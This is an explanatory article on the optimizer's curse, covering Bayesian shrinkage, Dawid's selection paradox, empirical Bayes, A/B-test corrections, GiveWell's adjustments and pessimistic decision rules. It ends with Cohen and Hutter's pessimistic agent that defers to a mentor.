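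This proof averages over true values as well as noise, so an agent with a sound prior can still expect disappointment for a particular list of true values. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, the prior has a mean of 0, and both the prior and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The highest corrected value then averages 0.42, half of the uncorrected 0.85. The agent undervalues the best options in other lists, which offsets this error when averaged over the prior.

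### When the correction changes the choice

If every option has the same prior and the same noise, α and m are the same for all of them, so the correction improves the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, as in titotal's first simulation.

titotal then made 15 of the 30 interventions "speculative". Their true effects came from the same distribution, but their errors had a standard deviation of 200, so α was 0.2 instead of 0.8. A speculative intervention now had to look four times as good as a well-studied one to have the same corrected value. An evaluator who used raw estimates chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and about 70% of its choices between the top candidates of the two kinds were wrong. It would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring speculative interventions altogether. With corrected values, it chose a well-studied intervention 90% of the time and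 was right 75% of the time. It also saved more lives on average than an evaluator who never considered speculative interventions, because it could still pick one whose estimate was high enough.

α depends on the ratio of noise to the spread of true effects, so noise alone is not a reason to reject a class of options. If the true effects of the speculative interventions had a standard deviation of 400, α would be 0.8 for them too, and their estimates should be discounted by the same factor as the others.

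GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, but titotal points out that it discounts some uncertain estimates. The evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, and GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13. With a prior mean of zero, that would be the right factor if the standard deviation of the noise were about 2.6 times that of the true effects.

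The correction makes a larger difference in the earlier case of ten actions, where five are worth 10 with noise of 2 and five are worth −20 with noise of 100. Suppose the agent's prior for every action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20.

| | Good actions | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| α | 400/404 = 0.99 | 400/10,400 = 0.038 |
| Corrected value of an estimate of 12 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Corrected value of an estimate of 100 | 99 | 3.8 |

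The best estimate among the good actions averages about 12. To beat it after the correction, a bad action would need an estimate of more than 300, which is over three standard deviations too high. The agent picks a bad action about once in 300 choices, whereas the naive optimizer picks one nine times in ten. The correction raises the average true value of the chosen action from −17.1 to 9.9. The agent can make this correction without knowing which actions are bad, as long as it knows which estimates are unreliable and roughly how large true values tend to be.

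When an agent can also do nothing, whether shrinkage keeps it from acting harmfully depends on the prior. In the earlier example with thirty harmful actions, each was worth −1, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averaged about +1. If the prior mean is 0, shrinkage makes every positive estimate smaller but leaves it positive, so the agent acts just as often as the naive optimizer. If the prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of +1 is corrected to −0.6, and the agent does nothing unless some estimate exceeds 4. The agent is protected here by its belief that most actions of this kind do harm, and it must get that belief from somewhere other than the estimates it is correcting.

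### Dawid's selection paradox

The proof appears to conflict with ordinary statistical practice. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how it performs over repeated experiments, insist on adjusting for selection when a researcher looks at the data before deciding which result to report. In a 1994 paper, Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesians make no such adjustment. In his words, their conclusions are already "fully conditioned on the data", so it makes no difference whether they chose a quantity in advance or picked it because it looked impressive. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians held this view until recent years.

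Surprisingly, the formula for C includes the chosen option's own estimate but not the number of options. The top-ranked drug out of ten receives the same correction as the top-ranked drug out of ten thousand if their estimates and noise are the same.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with a simulation. In each run, he drew true effects for ten drugs from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and added noise with a variance of 4, so α should be 0.2. He recorded one drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest estimate in another 500. For each one-unit increase in the estimate, the true effect rose by 0.19 among the random drugs and 0.20 among the winners. Although the winners had higher estimates, a winner and a randomly chosen drug with the same estimate had about the same true effect on average.

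In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, a later essay, Senn (2013) explains why the rivals do not matter. An agent that claims to know the exact bell curve from which true values come is claiming as much information as it would get from measuring thousands of drugs with almost no error. When Senn drew samples from such a curve, 10 or 100 draws gave a poor picture of its shape, and even 1,000 gave only a fair one. Nine noisy measurements from the current experiment therefore add practically nothing to what the prior already contains.

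Few agents know that much, so in his 2008 note Senn considered drugs from a single chemical class whose average effect the researcher does not know. The class average has its own prior, and each drug's effect varies around that average. The other drugs' estimates now matter because they are evidence about the class.

Ignoring this brings back part of the curse. Suppose half of the variance in true effects lies between classes and half within them, with the same noise as before. The highest of ten estimates then averages 3.26. An agent that multiplies each estimate by 0.2 without looking at the others expects 0.65 from its choice, but the drug is worth 0.36 on average. Without selection, drugs with a corrected value of 0.65 are worth 0.65 on average, so each corrected value is calibrated on its own. To remove the curse, the estimates must be calibrated given everything the agent has seen.

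In another of Senn's examples, the noise variance is 0.5, the top drug's estimate is 3, and the others average 1. The simple formula gives 2 for the top drug. If there are five drugs and all drugs in a class are equally good, the right answer is about 1.3, because each of the other four estimates is as informative about the top drug as its own. If half of the variance is within classes, the answer is again 2, regardless of the number of drugs. If more than half is within classes, the answer is slightly above 2, because the others' average of 1 is above the prior mean of 0, which suggests that the class is promising.

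Dawid's principle still holds in these examples. An agent that already has all the estimates learns nothing more from being told which one is highest. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) expresses this by comparing what an agent should believe given only the top estimate with what it should believe once it also knows that this estimate was the highest. The two beliefs can differ, but they are the same if the agent uses all the data from the start.

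Selection does matter if it hides data. Senn imagines a researcher who measures one drug 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. Suppose the drug's true effect has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each group average has noise with a variance of 4. A reader who treats the reported average as coming from an ordinary sample, and so multiplies it by 0.2, will overestimate the drug's effect by about 0.62 on average. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a similar result by Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott for experiments that researchers report only after two or more successes. A Bayesian reader must adjust for the selection if all the experiments share one unknown chance of success, but not if the chance is drawn afresh for each experiment.

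Dawid himself thought the paradox was a reason to be careful with convenient priors. In a comment accompanying Senn's essay, he warns that selecting a quantity after seeing the data, especially by optimizing, can make the conclusion far more sensitive to the prior. A prior chosen uncritically may then lead to conclusions that "you simply should not believe".

### Learning the prior from the options

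An agent with enough options can estimate the prior from its estimates of their values. Noise adds to the spread of these estimates, so their variance averages τ² + σ². If the agent knows σ², it can subtract it from the observed variance to estimate τ². It can use the average of the estimates as m. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

Suppose five projects have estimates of 3, 9, 10, 11 and 17, each with noise of standard deviation 3. Their average is 10 and their sample variance is 25. Subtracting the noise variance of 9 leaves 16, so α is 16/25, or 0.64. The top estimate falls from 17 to 14.5, and the lowest rises from 3 to 5.5.

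A hierarchical model also treats m and τ² as uncertain and gives them priors, as in Senn's model of a drug class. The corrected values then move toward a weighted average of the agent's original guess and the average of the estimates, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains. Gelman and his colleagues used hierarchical models to correct the value of decision trees, where the overestimate builds up over many choices.

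Willard James and Charles Stein reached a similar formula in 1961 without assuming a prior. For n options with equal noise, one version of their estimator moves every estimate toward the average and keeps the fraction

1 − (n − 3)σ²/S

of its distance from it, where S is the sum of the squared distances. For the five projects, S is 100, so the fraction is 0.82 and the top estimate falls to 15.7. (Empirical Bayes uses n − 1 in place of n − 3. With 100 options, the two methods give nearly the same answer.) If there are at least four options and the noise is normally distributed, the total squared error is smaller on average than that of the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. This is a striking guarantee, but it applies to the total. The estimate for a single option can get worse, and the likeliest victim is an option that really is far better than the rest.

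Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the same point about empirical Bayes in *Valuing Winners*. They add that the estimate of τ² is very noisy when there are only a few options. With two options, for example, the estimates will often differ by less than expected from noise alone. The estimated τ² is then zero, and the method treats both options as equally good.

### Evidence from online experiments

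Technology companies are well placed to learn a prior because they run thousands of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. They usually launch the changes that look best, so the curse inflates their forecasts.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a correction for experiments at Meta. They set the prior mean to 0 and learn τ² from past experiments. Uniform shrinkage would then apply the same prior to every new experiment. But if a few changes really do have very large effects, a bell-curve prior shrinks those too much. The hybrid method therefore gives each experiment its own prior variance,

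v = (V² + τ²)/4,

and uses v instead of τ² in the shrinkage formula. The more impressive the result, the larger v becomes and the smaller the share of the estimate that the method removes. If τ and σ are both 1, the two methods give these values:

| Estimate | After uniform shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

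This is the opposite of the right approach when one measurement in ten was secretly very bad and an estimate of 5 was a sign of a faulty measurement. At Meta, the method allows for rare large effects and assumes that the noise in each experiment is known. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable for sampling error, but not for faults in recording the data. A huge false result from such a fault would pass through almost uncorrected.

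Mudd and colleagues tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. They corrected the original results with each method and compared them with the results of the repeats. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with uniform shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). The true improvement may be larger, because the repeats are noisy too and even a perfect forecast would have shown some error. This test did not measure whether shrinkage would have led Meta to launch better products.

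In their simulations, uniform shrinkage did best when its prior was right, but it did worse than no correction when the true effects had very fat tails. Hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates however fat the tails were. They add that experiments on different product changes need no further adjustment for selection after shrinkage. But if a company tests the same change to its recommender system many times and keeps only the successful tests, shrinkage alone will not correct the estimate.

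### What the correction is for

Berman and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on what the decision maker wants to know, and they distinguish three quantities. The *selective winner's curse* is their name for the disappointment. The *global winner's curse* is the chosen option's estimate minus the true value of the best option. *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. The three are linked by a simple identity:

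selective curse − global curse = regret.

On average, this is the same split of the disappointment that followed from the original proof.

They compared nine methods in simulated experiments, mostly with two versions of a product, and found none that was best for every purpose. One method, cross-fitting, divides the data in half, chooses a winner on one half and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. It was best at removing the average error in the forecast when the versions were equally good or nearly so, but the raw estimates were better when the difference was large. In a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests, Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared errors, but the raw estimates gave the least regret.

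The raw estimates do well on regret because regret depends only on which version is chosen. The versions in these experiments have roughly equal noise, so shrinkage should not change their ranking. Splitting the data makes the choice worse. Suppose each version has 20 users and the true difference is half the standard deviation of individual outcomes. By the formula in *Valuing Winners*, a company picks the worse version 5.7% of the time if it compares them using all its data, and 13.2% of the time if it uses only half.

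A company that already has a well-tested product needs to know how much better a new version is, as well as which version is best, because the improvement must cover the cost of switching. If the company relies on the raw estimate for the winner, it will switch too often. But Berman and colleagues warn that many corrections reduce the average error only by making the estimate more variable, which may leave the company unable to say with confidence whether switching is worthwhile.

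## When shrinkage fails

The proof that the Bayesian correction works assumes that the agent has the right prior and the right estimate of the noise, but in practice either can be wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people tend to express ignorance by choosing a wide prior, which shrinks their estimates too little, so part of the curse remains.

### Wrong noise or a wrong prior

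In the earlier example with ten options, the true values and the noise both had a standard deviation of 1. The naive optimizer expected 2.18 on average but got 1.09, so its expected disappointment was also 1.09.

Now suppose the agent believes that the noise is only 0.5. It calculates

α = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8,

so it expects 1.74 from its choice and still gets 1.09. Its expected disappointment is 0.65, which means that the correction has removed only 40% of the original figure. An agent that knows the noise but believes true values are twice as spread out as they are makes exactly the same error, because it arrives at the same α.

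A mistaken prior mean distorts corrected values most when estimates are noisy, because a share 1 − α of the mistake passes into every corrected value. If the mean is 10 too high and α is 0.2, every corrected value is 8 too high. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this can't change which option ranks first, but it can lead the agent to act when it should do nothing.

If the agent misjudges the noise for only some of its options, it can also choose the wrong one. In titotal's simulation, the speculative interventions had noise of 200. Suppose the evaluator treats the well-studied interventions correctly but believes the noise in the speculative ones is 100. She then uses an α of 0.5 for them instead of 0.2, and picks one 69% of the time, compared with 10% under the right correction. Her choices save about 120 lives per million dollars, although she expects about 210. She would have saved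 about 155 by ignoring speculative interventions.

### How a wide search finds the flaws

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes the stronger claim on Arbital that if the prior or the noise estimates contain large flaws anywhere, a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find and exploit them. On this view, an agent cannot escape the curse by adding a Bayesian correction, because it will then select the options for which the correction is most wrong.

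Suppose, for example, that true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent believes that every estimate has noise of 1, so it halves each estimate. It is right about the noise for 999 of every 1,000 options, but the other option has noise of 10.

| Number of options | Chance of picking a misjudged option | Value the agent expects | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
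| 10 | 0.4% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 7.6 | 0.3 |

The flaw hardly matters when the agent has ten options, but with ten thousand it determines nearly every choice, and the agent does worse than it would have done with ten. An agent that knew about the rare bad measurements could protect itself by distrusting very high estimates, but this would depend on its being right about how rare and how bad those measurements were.

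The claim assumes that the flaws differ from option to option. If the agent had understated the noise by the same amount for every option, its ranking would have been correct, and searching more widely would have improved its choice while making its forecast worse. The flaws must also be large enough to make a mediocre option look better than the best of the others. If no option could look more than slightly better than it was, a wide search would still find a good one.

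Yudkowsky accepts that nobody has yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions. He says a wide search would be safe if the agent had a good prior and knew how noisy its estimates were, if its estimates were very precise, if the options shared most of their errors, or if the best option was ahead by more than the uncertainty. His claim is therefore a reason to doubt that a correction tested on a short list will work on a much longer one, but it doesn't show that every wide search ends badly.

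### Rational agents who disagree

People can also disagree about whether a prior is wrong. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) studied rational agents with differing priors, who may disagree even after seeing the same evidence. An agent who tries to choose the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she overrates than one whose chances she underrates.

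Suppose ten managers each choose one of ten projects. Each manager's estimate of a project's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the estimates are independent. On average, a manager will give her favourite project a 91% chance of success, while her colleagues will give it 50%. She will also give the projects they choose 50% on average, so all ten managers will expect to do better than the others.

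Van den Steen shows that this mechanism produces several other apparent biases. Agents credit successes to their own choices and blame failures on outside factors. A manager who was 91% sure of success has reason to regard a failure as bad luck. Agents also overestimate their control over the outcome and the precision of their estimates. An agent who chooses which sources of evidence to rely on, as well as which project to pursue, will tend to favour sources whose accuracy she overrates, and so will be too certain. Choosing between projects did not by itself have this effect on the analyst in earlier examples.

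Such a manager isn't mistaken by her own prior, because she has chosen the best project and expects no disappointment. She may still be wrong about how often such projects succeed. The disagreement with her colleagues doesn't alone settle who is wrong, but a long enough record of projects chosen this way will. If only half succeed, her forecasts are 41 percentage points too high on average, and if 91% succeed, her colleagues were wrong.

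If the manager considers her colleagues' judgment as good as her own, she should still move toward the average, because their opinions are nine more estimates of the same project. She can keep her 91% estimate only if she thinks she is better informed than they are, and the ten managers cannot all be right about that. Van den Steen's agents are rational in the sense that their choices follow from their beliefs, but those beliefs can be inaccurate. A well-meaning agent who is rational in this sense can therefore choose an action that a better-informed observer would expect to fail.

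### Priors that nobody can check

Many decisions have no record from which to learn a prior. Chris Smith, who was for a time mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, makes this objection in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic. He accepts that the Bayesian remedy may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the measured results. But few charitable programmes have been rigorously measured, and some causes are too new to have any record.

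He calls the remedy a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a method that seems simple but requires something people don't usually have. Here, the hard problem is judging poorly understood options, and the method requires a well-founded prior.

Chris Smith illustrates the difficulty with an atheist who puts the probability of an all-powerful god at 2%. The atheist probably couldn't explain why he chose 2% rather than 4% or 0.5%, and other atheists might say 10% or 0.001%. Smith has the same trouble with whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. He imagines giving it a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in his lifetime, then 1 in 100, then compromising on 1 in 1,000.

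The choice of prior can reverse a decision. Suppose an intervention has an estimated value of 1,000, the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 500, and the prior mean is 0. The corrected value is about 10 if true values have a standard deviation of 50, but 500 if they have a standard deviation of 500. A safe alternative worth 100 is therefore better under the first prior and worse under the second, and an evaluator with no data on similar interventions may have little reason to prefer either prior.

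Giving every possibility the same probability isn't a reliable fix when shrinkage fails. Chris Smith describes someone looking for a friend in a café one block away without knowing the direction. Treating left and right as equally likely works well, since a wrong guess only means a short walk. He contrasts this with a programme that gives people a vitamin at three times the dose researchers tested. An evaluator who assumed the extra benefit was equally likely to be more or less than proportional would be basing a probability on ignorance, when they could have asked someone who knows about vitamins.

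Readers who debated the essay objected that an agent must act somehow, and that in choosing how, it treats some outcomes as more important or more likely than others. They saw no advantage in leaving those judgments unstated. A Bayesian can also distinguish a firm 2% estimate from a vague one, because she revises the vague one more readily when new evidence arrives.

Readers also objected to Chris Smith's alternatives. He offers no formula, but he recommends favouring options that look good under several different models, testing models where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject. One reader pointed out that the curse also applies to choosing the option that looks good under the most models. Some options will pass more of these tests than they deserve, and the agent will tend to pick one of them.

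Another reader defended Smith with an example about coins. In a version with simple numbers, an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 75% of the time. It also has 30 unfamiliar coins. These are all fair, but the agent's prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. It tosses each of them three times, and three heads raise its estimate for a coin to 80%. In 98% of trials, at least one of the 30 lands heads all three times, and the agent chooses it over the 75% coin. The agent therefore finds the best coin less than 2% of the time, while a random pick would find it about 3% of the time.

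A critic answered that the example relies on the unfamiliar coins being fair, which the agent doesn't know. That is true, but agents often lack such knowledge. This agent follows the Bayesian procedure exactly, and by its own prior its expected disappointment is zero. Every method of choosing is subject to selection effects, as the critics say, but Smith is right that a correction based on guesswork may make an agent more confident in its choice without improving the choice.

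### GiveWell's adjustments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had already defended an informal version of the correction in a 2011 blog post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that people who estimate a donation's value with a formula full of rough guesses must adjust the result toward a prior, and that most adjust far too little. But he thought they could rarely make this adjustment well by explicit calculation. A formal prior would include only information he could name and justify, whereas his intuition drew on much more. He preferred to state the intuition openly and let others challenge it.

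Chris Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, however weak its justification. He therefore suspects that Karnofsky's intuitions are not really priors. He agrees with much of Karnofsky's practical advice, but regards it as ordinary critical thinking described in mathematical terms. For the optimizer's curse, it matters more whether the intuition reduces the error, and checking that requires results to compare it with.

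GiveWell adjusts the inputs to its models instead of shrinking its final estimates, as it explained in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It multiplies the headline effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74 because it has doubts about the trials and doesn't fully understand how the supplements prevent deaths. It takes the effect of seasonal malaria medicine roughly at face value, because the trials were well conducted and their results broadly agreed. It multiplies the effect of deworming by only 0.13, partly because the effect on income seems implausibly large given the small effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes.

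Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for critics of its work, had recommended that GiveWell instead give each input a range of possible values, simulate the final estimate many times, and rank programmes by a low result such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because its inputs already include sceptical adjustments. It also thinks its staff can judge a plausible effect of deworming on income better than they can judge a plausible cost-effectiveness figure for a whole programme. It did agree to publish ranges more often. In one illustration, its best guess is that mosquito nets in Uganda are 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27.

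Adjusting each input works only if staff remember to do it. When GiveWell reviewed its models, it found that it had taken some noisy data at face value. To estimate how much insecticide resistance weakened mosquito nets, it had averaged the laboratory tests in each country, although in many countries the results ranged from 0 to 100%. It had therefore reduced the value of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Measurement error may have directed money away from Chad. GiveWell proposed shrinking the estimates, either by moving each country's figure toward the regional average or by using an outside model that does something similar.

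GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't know whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, since it rarely observes the true values. The right factor for deworming could be higher or lower than 0.13. Adjusting the inputs also can't correct for an important benefit or harm that the model omits. GiveWell therefore also considers expert opinion and the charity's track record, although it has no settled method for weighing them against its estimates.

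### Evaluations that look reliable

The optimizer's curse can also affect organisations with plenty of data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines research that uses data to design a policy, meaning a rule for deciding who gets what. A resettlement agency, for example, might want a rule for sending refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Its records show whether each refugee found work in one city, but not whether the same person would have found work elsewhere. Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, choose the policy with the best predicted results, and then use predictions again to estimate how much it would help.

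Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. All but two evaluated the policy with predicted outcomes, and 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Many offered no justification, while others pointed out that their model was accurate, calibrated or tested on separate data. The survey covers one journal, and a paper that used a vulnerable method may still have reached the right answer.

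To show why these defences fail, Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that can be framed as choosing a drug dose. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. Researchers assign doses at random and fit a straight line that starts at zero. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. But it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so an optimizer that uses it picks the maximum, the only positive dose with no benefit.

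Random assignment does not help, because the error comes from fitting a straight line and not from differences between the patients at each dose. Splitting the sample does not help either. In the earlier case, the analyst's second set of estimates gave an unbiased forecast because its errors were independent of those in the first. Here a second group of patients produces almost the same line, which is wrong at the same doses.

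Calibration fails as a defence because researchers usually check it on average over the historical data. If they divided the patients into ten groups by predicted benefit, the top group would have a predicted average of 94.5 and a true average of 90.9. This gap of 3.6 is modest, but nearly all of it comes from the few doses near the maximum. The agent needs an accurate estimate for the option it will choose, which is a stricter requirement than being calibrated on average.

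Replacing the straight line with a more flexible model may not solve the problem. Researchers have to restrain flexible models to stop them fitting noise, and Bastani and colleagues show that this restraint can cause the same problem. In their example, refugees' job prospects depend on a personal trait, such as education, and not on where they live. Nearly all of them have gone to city B, so the data contain little information about city A. Ridge regression, a standard method that pulls a model's coefficients toward zero, attributes half of the trait's effect to the trait itself and half to having the trait in city B. The model therefore predicts that people with low values of the trait will do better in city A. Moving them there appears to raise employment but has no effect on it, and a second model trained on new data makes the same prediction.

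Ridge regression is a form of Bayesian shrinkage, with a prior centred on zero for every coefficient. Its predictions would be calibrated on average across the worlds that are likely under this prior. But in the world where the city makes no difference, they are wrong in a consistent direction, and the optimizer bases its policy on that error.

Bastani and colleagues built a more realistic simulation from published data on refugees in the United States. It had 43 locations and 33,000 past placements, and they designed it so that no rearrangement of refugees could raise the expected employment rate when every location was full. A method that combines many small decision trees nevertheless estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22 to 75% reported in published studies of refugee matching. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains. Evaluating the policy with models fitted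 to resampled data removed most of the error for one method, reduced it for another and did not help the third.

The simulation shows that this type of evaluation can produce a large estimated benefit where none exists. It does not show that the real matching programmes are ineffective. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two teams that had proposed such programmes, and one team later developed estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes.

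Such estimates use only the refugees who happened to be placed in the city the new policy recommends, and give more weight to those whose placement was less likely. They are unbiased if the original placements were random with known probabilities and the researchers test the policy on data they did not use to design it. With 43 cities, however, few placements match the recommendation, so the estimates are very noisy. Bastani and colleagues therefore consider a medium amount of data the most dangerous. An agency with about 30,000 records can fit a model that passes the usual tests, but may have too few matching cases to discover that the promised gain is false.

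## Cautious decision rules that need no trusted prior

An agent without a trustworthy prior can leave its estimates as they are and change how it chooses. It can favour options it has measured well, search less hard for the best one, have someone else evaluate the top-ranked option, or keep to a familiar option until the case for change is strong. These rules still need information, such as how noisy each estimate is or a record of how people normally act, but that is often easier to get than the distribution of the options' true values.

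### Three meanings of caution

*Caution* can mean three different changes to an agent. Shrinkage changes its beliefs about what an option is worth. Conservatism changes its decision rule, so that it favours well-understood options more than its raw estimates alone would justify. Risk aversion changes its preferences over outcomes. For example, a risk-averse farmer may choose a reliable crop over one with a larger average harvest because a single failure would ruin him, even if he knows both averages exactly.

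The three can recommend different options. Suppose an agent must choose one of four projects, and its prior for their true values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. "Luck" in the table is the standard deviation of a project's payoff around its true value. More study would reduce the noise but not the luck. The conservative rule ranks projects by the estimate minus twice the noise. The risk-averse agent ranks them by the corrected value minus half the standard deviation of the payoff, which includes both luck and the agent's remaining uncertainty about the true value.

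| Project | Estimate | Noise | Luck | Corrected value | Estimate minus twice the noise | Risk-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | 15 | 3.0 | −25 | −5.7 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 15 | **9.6** | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 20 | 7.9 | **6** | −2.1 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 3 | **4.5** |

A naive optimizer picks A. An agent that uses shrinkage picks B, because shrinkage cuts A's very noisy estimate to a fifth of its original size. A conservative agent picks C, whose average outcome it knows almost exactly. A risk-averse agent picks D, because C could easily produce a large loss despite its well-established average.

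Risk aversion alone doesn't protect an agent from the optimizer's curse. If the risk-averse agent had believed the raw estimates and subtracted only half the luck, A would have scored 7.5 and D 5, so the agent would have chosen A, as the naive optimizer did.

### Ranking options by a lower bound

In decision theory and machine learning, *pessimism* usually means ranking each option by a value that it probably exceeds:

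L = V − zσ.

The number z determines how heavily the agent penalises noise. If z is 0, the agent is a naive optimizer. If every option is equally noisy, the penalty is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change.

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, showed how to set z so that the bound remains valid after selection. Every option's true value is at least as high as its lower bound if no estimate is too high by more than z standard deviations. The agent therefore chooses z so that this holds for the whole list with a probability of, say, 95%. Since the bounds then hold for all the options at once, they also hold for the one the agent picks, and it needs no further correction. For independent, normally distributed errors, the required values are:

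| Number of options | z for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.57 |
| 30 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 4.41 |

An earlier example had five actions worth 10 and five worth −20 whose estimates were much noisier. With z at 2.57, a bad action needs an estimate of about 264 to beat the best of the good ones. The agent picks a bad action about 1% of the time, and its choice is worth 9.7 on average, compared with −17.1 for the naive optimizer. Shrinkage did slightly better, averaging 9.9, but required a prior.

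Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their rule to 14 American social programmes, using estimates from randomized trials of the benefit per dollar of net government spending. A naive optimizer would give the whole budget to the programme with the highest estimate. The lower-bound rule can also consider mixtures, whose estimates are less noisy because independent errors partly cancel. (An even split between two equally noisy programmes has about 30% less noise than either alone.)

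### Options with little data

A lower bound also limits how much value the agent loses by choosing wrongly. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option m, as before, and suppose no estimate is wrong by more than z standard deviations in either direction. Then

μₖ ≥ Vₖ − zσₖ ≥ Vₘ − zσₘ ≥ μₘ − 2zσₘ.

The middle step holds because the agent chose the option with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2zσₘ, which depends on the noise in the best option's estimate but not on the noise in the others. For the naive optimizer, the same argument gives a limit of z(σₘ + σₖ), which can be very large because the option it chooses may be the noisiest on the list.

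Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a more general version for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot run new trials. Suppose the records contain 100 trials of an action worth 1 and one trial each of 20 actions worth 0. If one trial has noise of 1, the average of 100 trials has noise of 0.1. The naive optimizer picks one of the 20 worthless actions 97% of the time. With z at 3, the pessimistic agent does so 0.2% of the time.

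When a task has many steps, the agent works backward from the last one and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each. Its loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. Unlike most earlier theory, this result doesn't require the records to cover every possible action. An agent that can still experiment usually adds a bonus for uncertainty instead, because trying a poorly understood action teaches it something.

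Pessimism does poorly when the best option has little data. Suppose the records contain 100 trials of an action worth 1 and a single trial of an action worth 3. The naive optimizer picks the better action 98% of the time, and the pessimistic agent only 24% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits the loss to at most 6.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) turns this into a general objection. Pessimistic rules, rules that ignore noise, and rules that favor options with noisier estimates can all have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible, so worst-case analysis gives little reason to choose pessimism. The argument for pessimism is strongest when the agent has reason to think that the best option is among those it has measured well, as when its records come from competent people.

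### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A lower bound protects against random error in the estimates, but an agent may also have a mistaken picture of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent to deal with this. It considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It then chooses in three steps:

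1. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models.
3. It follows the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also let a mentor, such as a human, act in its place. It tends to do this when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than its own pessimistic plan would, and it always does so when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

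The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. For any such event, one can imagine a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the imaginary world on its list, and any plan that leads directly to the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore finds another plan or defers to the mentor, without having to be told which events are dangerous.

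The probability that the agent never causes the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is the prior probability of the imaginary one divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of 0.99995. A long period in which the mentor acts first would raise w and allow a lower β.

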